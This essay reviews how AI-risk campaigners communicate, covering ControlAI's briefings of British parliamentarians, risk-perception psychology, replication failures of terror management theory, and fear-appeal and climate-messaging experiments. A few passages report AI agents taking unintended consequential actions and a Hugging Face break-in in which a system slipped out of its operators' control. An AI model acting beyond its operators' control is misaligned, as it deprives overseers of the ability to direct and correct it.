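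The community has long feared that publicity about AI risk would start a race to build AI. A warning has to make two claims, that AI will be enormously powerful and that building it in a hurry could be disastrous for everyone, including the builders. The first claim is easier to grasp and has to come first, because the danger depends on it. A listener who takes in only that claim may decide that the right people should build AI before the wrong ones do. But keeping the discussion among experts did not prevent a race either. *What just happened?*, an insider's history, describes how alignment researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies "under the banner of safety", though they understood both claims as well as anyone. The fear also carries less weight now than it did in 2014, since hardly anyone in 2026 still needs to be told that AI could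 be powerful.

After the extinction statement of 2023, some other members worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. If AI took another twenty years to become dangerous, they thought, people would remember a false alarm and stop listening just as the risk became acute. Others answered that AI would keep doing startling things, so nobody would find the warnings silly. Events have supported this answer so far. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan described several cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. Anyone who names a date, as some of the most alarmed researchers do, still risks crying wolf.

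Partisanship is another worry. Campaigners advise AI experts to keep quiet in public about every other political issue, because listeners from the opposing party may dismiss both the expert and the warning. The split that has opened between American liberals and conservatives makes this advice seem prudent, but such a split isn't inevitable everywhere. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. She would have expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel quite different, but a politician's party mattered less than factors such as a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology.

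Anton Leicht told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin the community's strongest assets, which he says are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulating AI. One case gives this some support. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman little more than two weeks after making him its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut the race down. But Leicht concedes that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he doesn't know how to close it.

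His fear that a broad movement would drop existential risk assumes that the issue already has a secure place on the agenda. In Seismic's 2025 poll it came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, and Transformer argues that it may need a coalition with other causes to get there at all. Keeping the discussion inside the community has also let lobbyists and populist politicians define the subject in their own terms. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an insider's essay from 2026, argues that good safety practices already exist, but that governments don't enforce them because few of the people who shape AI policy believe there is a problem.

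### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many critics of the dry style assume that caveats make a speaker less believable. One supporter complained that when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the rest of the community buried its simple message in qualifications, implying to most people that the subject was too complicated for them.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that communicators can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw a plain figure, and others saw a figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but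 their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. A campaigner who has a range should therefore give it rather than say vaguely that nobody can be sure.

The figures in those experiments were measured, however, while a p(doom) is a personal judgement. When one researcher says 5 percent and another says 50, the gap reflects disagreement rather than a margin of error. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities generally did no harm, while open disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects. The community's public arguments over whose estimate is right may therefore hurt it more than its caveats do.

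A text can also be more persuasive but less trusted. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Participants trusted the two texts about equally when the subject was Covid vaccines. When it was nuclear power, they trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive one came away more supportive of nuclear power. A campaign that needs quick support might therefore choose a different approach from one that needs lasting public trust.

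The strongest reason to admit uncertainty early is that the facts may change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a Covid vaccine worked, then gave them conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who had seen the confident version. AI campaigners whose confident warnings prove wrong may lose trust in the same way. But a public health authority starts with a standing that few of them have, and none of these experiments dealt with a danger as strange as human extinction.

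### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. It asked them to sign a short statement that opened by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, who had said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". García Martínez writes that its staff showed a draft to several MPs and parliamentary aides, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 backed the campaign.

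This success counts against the view that the extinction frame repels everyone outside the community. ControlAI used no film or celebrities. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, says it tells lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". But the campaign also avoided most of the habits that critics complain about. Its statement is three short paragraphs with no probabilities or thought experiments, and its staff explained the problem face to face. The campaign shows that analytical argument can work when it is brief and plain, but it doesn't show that the community's usual way of arguing works.

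Signing the statement also commits people to less than the word "extinction" suggests. Its opening sentence reports what others have said about extinction. The statement itself says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A cautious MP could sign it without a firm view on whether AI will kill everyone. One signatory, the sponsor of a bill on superintelligence, made the case on PoliticsHome entirely in terms of national security.

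*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the result. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, says most politicians had never heard of the risk, while other organisations behaved as though politicians had heard the argument and needed persuading. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* partly supports this, reporting that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. If Alfour is right, the community's mistake was to talk to too few people, and its tone mattered much less. This explanation fits politicians better than the general public, most of whom now say the risk worries them.

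The most detailed evaluation of the campaign comes from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. They acknowledge the conflict of interest. By May 2026, they report, about 48.5 percent of the politicians who had a briefing and had not already supported the cause went on to sign. That is a high rate, but politicians who agree to meet an unknown campaign group are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email. The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, of which these three are the most useful:

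| Campaign and starting year | Aim | Supporters | Duration | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
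| The Big Ask (2005) | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest. Its total is less comparable than it looks, however, because 32 of the 125 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and about half of the rest were in the House of Lords. That leaves fewer than 50 MPs, against 87 for the People's Pledge in a shorter time. But the People's Pledge had well-connected founders and a popular cause, and ControlAI had neither. The Big Ask contributed to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The musician Thom Yorke helped to launch it, and some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. ControlAI had much less public pressure behind it. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluation credits with only five to ten signatures.

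Nobody can say how many politicians would have signed a different statement, because ControlAI had no comparison group that was shown another message, such as one about lost jobs, or had an actor at the meeting. García Martínez names other influences, including sexualised deepfakes and how quickly AI was changing everyday life. She also recalls that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the supporters began to recruit one another. Many later signatories may have been responding more to a trusted colleague than to the argument.

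Her account of what earned politicians' trust is close to the experimental findings. She recommends being open about how certain one is, and says that a confident performance makes people in Parliament suspicious. One politician interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, she began proposing next steps earlier in the conversation. The complaint was about efficacy, and neither better evidence nor a more frightening description of the danger would have answered it.

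The signatures have led to activity in Parliament, but not yet to a law. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that on 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely pass. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

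*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that the Welsh MP was due to lead the debate in November. On 30 November, PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported a warning from the prime minister that closely matched ControlAI's message. But Burnham's AI minister had told Parliament about that summer's runaway agents twelve weeks earlier, and Burnham could have reached the same conclusion from those incidents alone.

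## Why unprecedented catastrophes are hard to feel

People can accept an argument that something is dangerous without fearing it, and they can fear things they know are fairly safe. Psychologists have studied this gap since the 1970s, and campaigners cite their findings to explain why warnings about AI don't alarm people. Some of the findings have held up well, including one that predicts people should find AI frightening, but others failed when researchers repeated the experiments.

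### Feelings and probabilities

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people react to risks directly, with worry, fear or dread, as well as by calculation. Earlier theories of decision-making had assumed only the calculation, in which people combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. When the two conflict, people often follow the feeling. Someone may be terrified of flying but relaxed in a car, while knowing that the car is more dangerous. The paper's explanation is that fear depends heavily on how soon a danger will arrive and how vividly a person can picture it, and only weakly on its probability.

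*Risk as Feelings* proposes a theory and reviews other people's research. Christopher Hsee, who co-wrote it, published an experiment with Yuval Rottenstreich in the same year that illustrates the theory. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of losing was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so the probability made much less difference. Peter McGraw and colleagues (2010) doubted that emotion was the cause, because people can easily multiply dollars by a percentage but can't do the same with a shock. On either explanation, a listener who pictures human extinction may react much the same whether the speaker puts the chance at 5 percent or 50, and the community's long disputes over the number may do little to change how afraid people feel.

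### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate hazards on a list of characteristics, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk and whether scientists understood it. The ratings fell into two clusters. One, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics, although no accident at a nuclear power station had yet killed large numbers of the public.

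Recent research supports the two dimensions, with qualifications. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including new worries such as fake news. They found the same two dimensions in the averaged ratings but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact always clustered with dread, but for half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third cluster. Slovic's dimensions therefore describe how a population sees a range of hazards better than they describe how one person sees a single hazard.

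Advanced AI, as the AI safety community describes it, would fall in the most frightening part of that map. It is new, few people understand it, nobody asked the public's permission to build it, and the feared outcome is uncontrollable and fatal to everyone. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center suggest that Americans already see it partly this way. Respondents rate AI scientists lower than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences.

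Sokolowska and Rey found that people have a very strong tendency to see less risk in whatever they consider useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applied Slovic's method to AI and found that the public saw more risk than academic experts did, but gave risk only half as much weight as benefit when judging AI's overall value. A person who depends on a chatbot at work may therefore find AI harder to dread than someone who has only read about it.

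### Remembered examples

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this the availability heuristic. In their best-known experiment, they asked people whether letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most people chose the start, because words beginning with K are easier to think of. But K is more common in third place. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful repeat in 2016 with about 2,900 people.

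A related finding has replicated less well. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either a small or a larger number of occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for more examples struggled and then rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that this result did not appear in a large, nationally representative sample or in a later preregistered replication, although a meta-analysis of many mostly small studies found a moderate effect.

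Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) first applied this idea to danger in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asking people to estimate how often various causes kill. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some specific causes regardless of their true frequency. Textbooks later attributed this exaggeration to news coverage of dramatic deaths. Work by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur, described in Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), contradicts this explanation. He found that people's judgements are influenced more by deaths among people they know than by media coverage.

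The availability heuristic predicts that people will think extinction by AI is unlikely, because nobody can remember a case. Films supply imagined examples, such as *The Terminator*, which the Minnesota truck driver mentioned to a reporter. But if Pachur is right, a film or a news story will usually affect people's judgment of a risk less than something that happened to a friend.

### One victim and many

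Charity campaigners have long believed that a story about one named child raises more money than a statistic about millions. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 2007 by giving people $5 for filling in a survey and inviting them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations to $1.43. Slovic and others have since argued that compassion starts to fade when there are two victims instead of one.

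Much of the advice to tell human stories rests on this research, which is weaker than its fame suggests. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined the earlier experiments and found a very small average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no evidence that identifying a victim increased donations.

If compassion fades as the number of victims grows, the prospect of some eight billion deaths ought to numb people. But unlike a distant famine, extinction would also kill the listener and the listener's children. A speaker can always describe one of the victims, as Yudkowsky did at the end of the TIME article, but the story has to be about the future because nobody can name someone whom a runaway AI has already killed.

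### Distance in time and likelihood

An event is psychologically distant when it feels far off in time or place, improbable, or unlike anything in one's own life. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998) found that people describe an activity by its purpose when it is planned for next year and by its details when it is planned for tomorrow. Reading a book, for example, changes from "broadening my horizons" to turning pages. Liberman and Trope's theory implies that people think about a remote catastrophe in the abstract. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear responds to immediacy and vividness, so an abstract catastrophe should frighten people less.

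Climate campaigners took up this idea and tried to make the problem feel closer. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) reviewed the results and concluded that most people already saw climate change as happening here and now. They found no consistent evidence that a sense of distance kept people from acting. The same may be true of AI. Most of the public thinks AI is already developing too quickly, so campaigners who assume that people see it as a problem for the next century will misjudge their audience.

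### Repeated doubling

People underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps multiplying. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed this in 1975 by giving people the first few values of a rapidly growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asking them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

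Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every six months. After six months it can do two-hour tasks. An observer who expects it to keep gaining one hour every six months will be close after a year, predicting three hours when the system can manage four, but far off after two years, predicting five hours when it can manage sixteen.

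| Time from start | Straight-line guess | Actual length with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 years | 7 hours | 64 hours |
| 4 years | 9 hours | 256 hours |
| 5 years | 11 hours | 1,024 hours |

By the fifth year the observer expects a system that can do a long day's work, but the real one can do about six months' work. It gained half of that capacity in the last half-year, so a warning given at four and a half years would have seemed exaggerated to anyone judging by what the system could already do. The table doesn't show that any real trend will continue. If progress levels off, the straight-line guess may be closer.

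The tendency to mistake exponential growth for linear growth is well established, but people can partly overcome it. In the spring of 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading linearly, and that correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing.

### Three barriers to the extinction frame

Trippenbach and colleagues combine some of this research into an argument that leading with extinction will not mobilise the public:

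1. Reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the message. A title as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches attention and then sets off this defence.
2. People misjudge exponential growth. They therefore find it unrealistic that AI could speed up its own development and become dangerous within a few years, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.
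3. People engage poorly with information that they can't relate to themselves, and nothing in human experience resembles an AI takeover.

They conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that are close and easy to imagine, such as a child's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They expect members of the AI safety community to find this counterintuitive, because warnings of mortal danger moved those members to act. They answer that the community is unusual, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

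The argument is meant to explain why people don't mobilise, but its mechanisms would mostly make them unconcerned. People who reject a warning, or find it unrealistic, should tell pollsters that they aren't worried. Yet most people already reported concern when Trippenbach and colleagues were writing, and most Americans still did in the autumn of 2026. Many people evidently take in the message and still do nothing. A belief that they can't make a difference would explain that better than denial does.

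### The replication record on reminders of death

The argument for the first barrier rests on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's values and their own self-esteem. In an early experiment, judges who had just answered two questions about their own death set bail for a minor offence about nine times higher than judges who had not. Hundreds of similar studies followed, and the theory entered textbooks.

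Large replications have mostly failed to support it. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants tried to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment. In the original, Americans who reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published description, and the other half followed a procedure that the team had developed with help from the original researchers. Neither half found the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports similar failures with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

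Defenders of the theory objected. At least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, the months around Donald Trump's election, when the laboratories collected their data. Others disputed which laboratories and participants the team should have counted. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) therefore reanalysed the results under many rules for inclusion, and found evidence against the effect under most of them.

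Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies of terror management theory, using several statistical methods that often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect a real effect, but that most had too few participants and many findings may be spurious. They advise future researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which would mean that a reminder of death accounts for some 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and suggests that the review may mark the end of the theory.

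The most useful result for AI campaigners comes from *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), which concerns whether people avoid thoughts of death. Students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in the gaps in words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, but at most about 0.2 more out of a possible six. The thoughts were strongest immediately after writing and weaker after the students had read an article about a hotel. Terror management researchers had assumed the reverse, that people first suppress thoughts of death and the thoughts later return. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the results, treats the contradiction as a serious problem for the theory.

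These results leave the first barrier with little support. Even if the theory were sound, it would not support the conclusion Trippenbach and colleagues draw from it, because the classic experiments measure how firmly people hold to their existing values after thinking about death, not whether they reject a warning. Someone whose values include protecting children or distrusting large companies might defend them by supporting limits on AI. Other research shows that people dislike talking about death, with their families for example, and a campaigner may well lose some listeners by raising it. But the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement can't all have unusual temperaments, so ordinary people can accept such a warning too.

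### Growth curves and personal reference

The second barrier, misjudging growth, has stronger support in psychology, but it affects less of the argument. It makes people think that dangerous AI is further off than it is. That should weaken their sense of urgency, but it doesn't stop them from fearing a machine that nobody controls. A campaigner can also avoid the problem by comparing what AI systems did last year with what they do now, without asking anyone to project future growth.

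The third barrier is based on a finding about memory. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed people a list of adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it was printed in large letters, meant the same as another word or described them. People later remembered best the words they had applied to themselves. The effect is reliable, and Trippenbach and colleagues correctly define it as an advantage in recall. But remembering an adjective is very different from caring about a political issue, so the experiment can't show that people fail to engage with dangers outside their experience. Availability and Pachur's finding about deaths in one's own circle provide stronger support for this barrier.

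Slovic's research shows that unfamiliarity can add to fear, which is a problem for all three barriers. It doesn't contradict availability, because judging how likely something is differs from dreading it. A person can think an AI catastrophe is improbable because they can't recall an example, and still dread it, which fits the polls fairly well.

### Nuclear war and the missing Hiroshima

A global nuclear war was also unprecedented, yet the threat of one moved millions of people to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this counterexample. They accept that the 1983 television film *The Day After* influenced opinion, but they say that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience at the time. Two cities had been destroyed, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War.

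This reply about personal reference is reasonable, but it fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where the film was made. No enemy had bombed cities on the American mainland, and Americans under about forty had no memory of the war. Most of them knew Hiroshima only from photographs and films. If those were enough to make nuclear war imaginable, people can fear a catastrophe without having lived through anything like it, and second-hand images might make an AI catastrophe imaginable too. The reply also doesn't address the first barrier. Nuclear war reminds people of death at least as forcefully as AI does, so if such reminders made people reject a message, the anti-nuclear movement should have failed too.

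Real examples of harm involving AI have begun to appear. When Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, the best-known cases were suicides after conversations with chatbots. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, so campaigners explaining loss of control can now point to a specific event with a known victim.

These incidents are a poor match for Hiroshima, however. The bombing showed people the harm itself, and they had only to imagine more of it. The break-in showed a system slipping out of its operators' control, but the damage was to computers, so listeners still have to be persuaded that the same failing could one day kill large numbers of people. The suicides involved real deaths and grieving families, but they don't suggest a machine pursuing its own goals. No single incident has yet combined loss of control with human deaths. People gave much the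 same answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life before and after the break-in, which is consistent with a modest effect at best. An incident could, though, make people more afraid of a takeover without changing their answer to that question.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

Most of these experiments measured a response within minutes, in people who saw the material once and alone. Rife and colleagues studied only students, who took part online during the first year of the pandemic, when death was in the news every day. A campaign lasts for months, and people hear its message many times, from friends as well as strangers, and hear from its opponents too. A small laboratory effect might grow or disappear under those conditions.

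The mechanisms also predict different reactions, and campaigners cannot tell from the research which will prevail. Availability and psychological distance would have explained public indifference to AI, but dread explains equally well why most people now say they are worried. Because the theories can account for either outcome, they are a weak basis for predicting how an audience will respond to a particular film or speech.

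Laboratory findings are useful mainly as a source of ideas for campaigners, such as describing a specific incident, replacing a growth curve with two dated examples, or spending less time defending an exact probability. Finding out whether these ideas lead people to act requires testing real messages about AI and counting actions such as signatures or letters. The experiments on reminders of death mostly measured opinions and how people completed word fragments.

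## What experiments on emotional appeals have found

Health and climate research provides the best evidence on whether emotional messages work better than analytical ones, but it is mostly indirect because few experiments compared the two. Most compared a frightening message with a milder one, or an emotional message with something unrelated. Health campaigners have tried for decades to frighten people into quitting smoking, using condoms and getting tested for cancer, and researchers have measured the results. Climate researchers started later but have run some of the largest experiments.

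### How a frightening message is supposed to work

Researchers use the term fear appeal for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified several ways in which such a message can fail. As *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts, anxious people may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or protect themselves by forgetting or playing down the threat. Later theorists tried to work out when people react like this and when they do as the message recommends. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about alcohol, describes the extended parallel process model as one of the most widely applied theories. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published it in 1992. It has four steps:

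1. A person judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. They ask whether they can do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would help (response efficacy).
3. If both answers are yes, they act to reduce the danger.
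4. If either answer is no, they can't reduce the danger, so they try to reduce the fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or attacking the speaker.

Suppose a council writes to parents in old houses to tell them that their pipes release lead, which can damage children's brains, but doesn't tell them what they can do about it. A mother who reads the letter sees that the harm is serious and that her child is exposed, but she rents her home and can't replace the pipes. She may tell herself that she drank the same water as a girl and came to no harm. Now suppose the council also tells her that the library gives out free filters that fit on a tap in two minutes and remove almost all the lead. The threat is the same, but the model now predicts that she will fetch a filter.

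### Half a century of fear appeals

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

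An effect of this size means that the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. If 50 out of 100 people would book a blood test after reading a mild leaflet, about 61 would book one after reading a frightening leaflet. If only 10 would book after the mild leaflet, about 16 would after the frightening one. Either gain would be useful to a health service that reaches millions of people, but most people would do the same whichever leaflet they read.

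Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. In the blood-test example, that means about 67 bookings rather than 58. The difference supports only part of Witte's model, because messages without such a statement still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

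Individual experiments were less consistent. In a 2009 anti-smoking study, Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella found that, as the model predicts, a stronger threat had no effect on intentions when the message did little to build efficacy and a large effect (0.81) when it did more. Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, who tried to persuade women to exercise, found about as large an effect with no efficacy statement (1.42) as with both kinds of efficacy statement (1.22), though each comparison had only 40 people. In a 1966 study, smokers who received the more frightening message were much less likely to get the check it recommended.

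Fear appeals also worked about twice as well for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, as for something they must keep doing, such as exercising. They worked better when they stressed both how severe the harm was and how exposed the audience was. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no difference, although only 21 samples tested this. Messages that used the word "death" did about as well as those that did not, which is more evidence against the idea that people reject a warning because it reminds them they will die.

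These comparisons need some caution because messages with an efficacy statement may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, and fewer than a third of the studies measured whether people felt afraid. Many also measured only attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a later review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart did not get more people vaccinated against tetanus than a plain one. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some researchers still believe fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

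### Climate messages and costly action

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Another asked participants to write a letter for a child to read in the future. Afterwards participants rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and decided whether to share a fact about the climate on social media. They could also do a tedious task, searching lists of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page a participant finished, up to eight pages.

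The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. It also reduced the number of trees they earned and lowered support for climate policy among people who already had doubts about climate change. No approach led people to earn more trees than the control group, who had read a passage of literature.

Vlasceanu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in tree planting. The approaches that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Or a vivid account of a huge problem may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but a message that people share doesn't necessarily get them to put in effort. Messages that don't rely on fear can also increase sharing. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action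 to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that stressing the issue's social relevance was the most effective way to get them to share news articles.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring political action than a number-searching task does. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, then invited them to do what campaigners usually ask for: sign up for newsletters, share a video, sign a petition, write to their representative, donate, or promise to attend a march. The control group watched a video about tying knots.

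The message that worked most consistently gave examples of successful climate campaigns, showed the atmosphere at marches, and asked people to recall or imagine making friends through activism. It raised scores for public awareness, such as sharing and marching, by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and scores for political action by 6 points. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports these gains as 30 percent and nearly 14 percent, relative to the control group's starting level. The scores combine what people did with what they promised to do, and promises are easy to make, so the gains do not mean that 10 or 30 more people in every hundred took action. In the control group, 65 percent committed to attending climate marches, but only 19 percent reported signing a petition that was in front of them.

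Nobody knows how long the gains lasted. Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again after two weeks and found no differences between the groups, but only a quarter of the participants replied, too few to detect a modest effect. A longer programme might have more lasting effects. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave 31 Dutch university students six weeks of lessons and activities, and reported more advocacy and activism. The result is promising at most, because the control group had only 27 students.

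The best evidence from outside a survey comes from an experiment with Facebook adverts for the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, randomly varied adverts for local climate talks, which reached over 350,000 users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Some adverts politely invited people to come, while others told them not to stand by idly. The pictures showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. The blunt wording worked better than the polite wording, and it worked best with the flood picture. Yet people had told the researchers beforehand that a "gentle and polite" approach would motivate them, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Focus groups could mislead campaigners in the same way.

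Urgency worked best on Facebook and optimism worked best in the American survey, but the two results are compatible. None of the adverts was hopeful, so the trial can't show that urgency beats hope. Like the council's second letter, the flood advert paired a threat with a single easy step, in this case clicking a link about a nearby talk. Clicking takes about as little effort as sharing a post, which gloomy messages also encouraged. In *Tell, don’t ask*, an interview about the trial, Shreedhar (2026) conceded that the team could not measure how many people turned up. The adverts did best in Birmingham and worst in Cardiff, even though Cardiff faces a higher risk of flooding.

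### Making a distant risk personal

If people are unmoved by a danger because it feels remote, a message connecting it to their own lives should help. AI systems can now write such a message for each person, and two research teams tested the idea in 2026.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments to compare an emotional message with a dry one that has the same content. Some of the 1,654 American parents in the study read a factual report describing two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Others read the same content as a letter from a stranger living in 2050, or from their own child, whose name, age and home town they had supplied. Both letters made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether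 they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter from their own child did no better than the stranger's.

The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which might have weakened parents' belief that action would work, although the study was not designed to test this. The results don't rule out a modest effect on donations. The analysis also included only people who had read both futures, and more of them were in the group given the report, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. Still, parents who read the highly personal letters felt moved by them but acted much like those who had read a policy summary.

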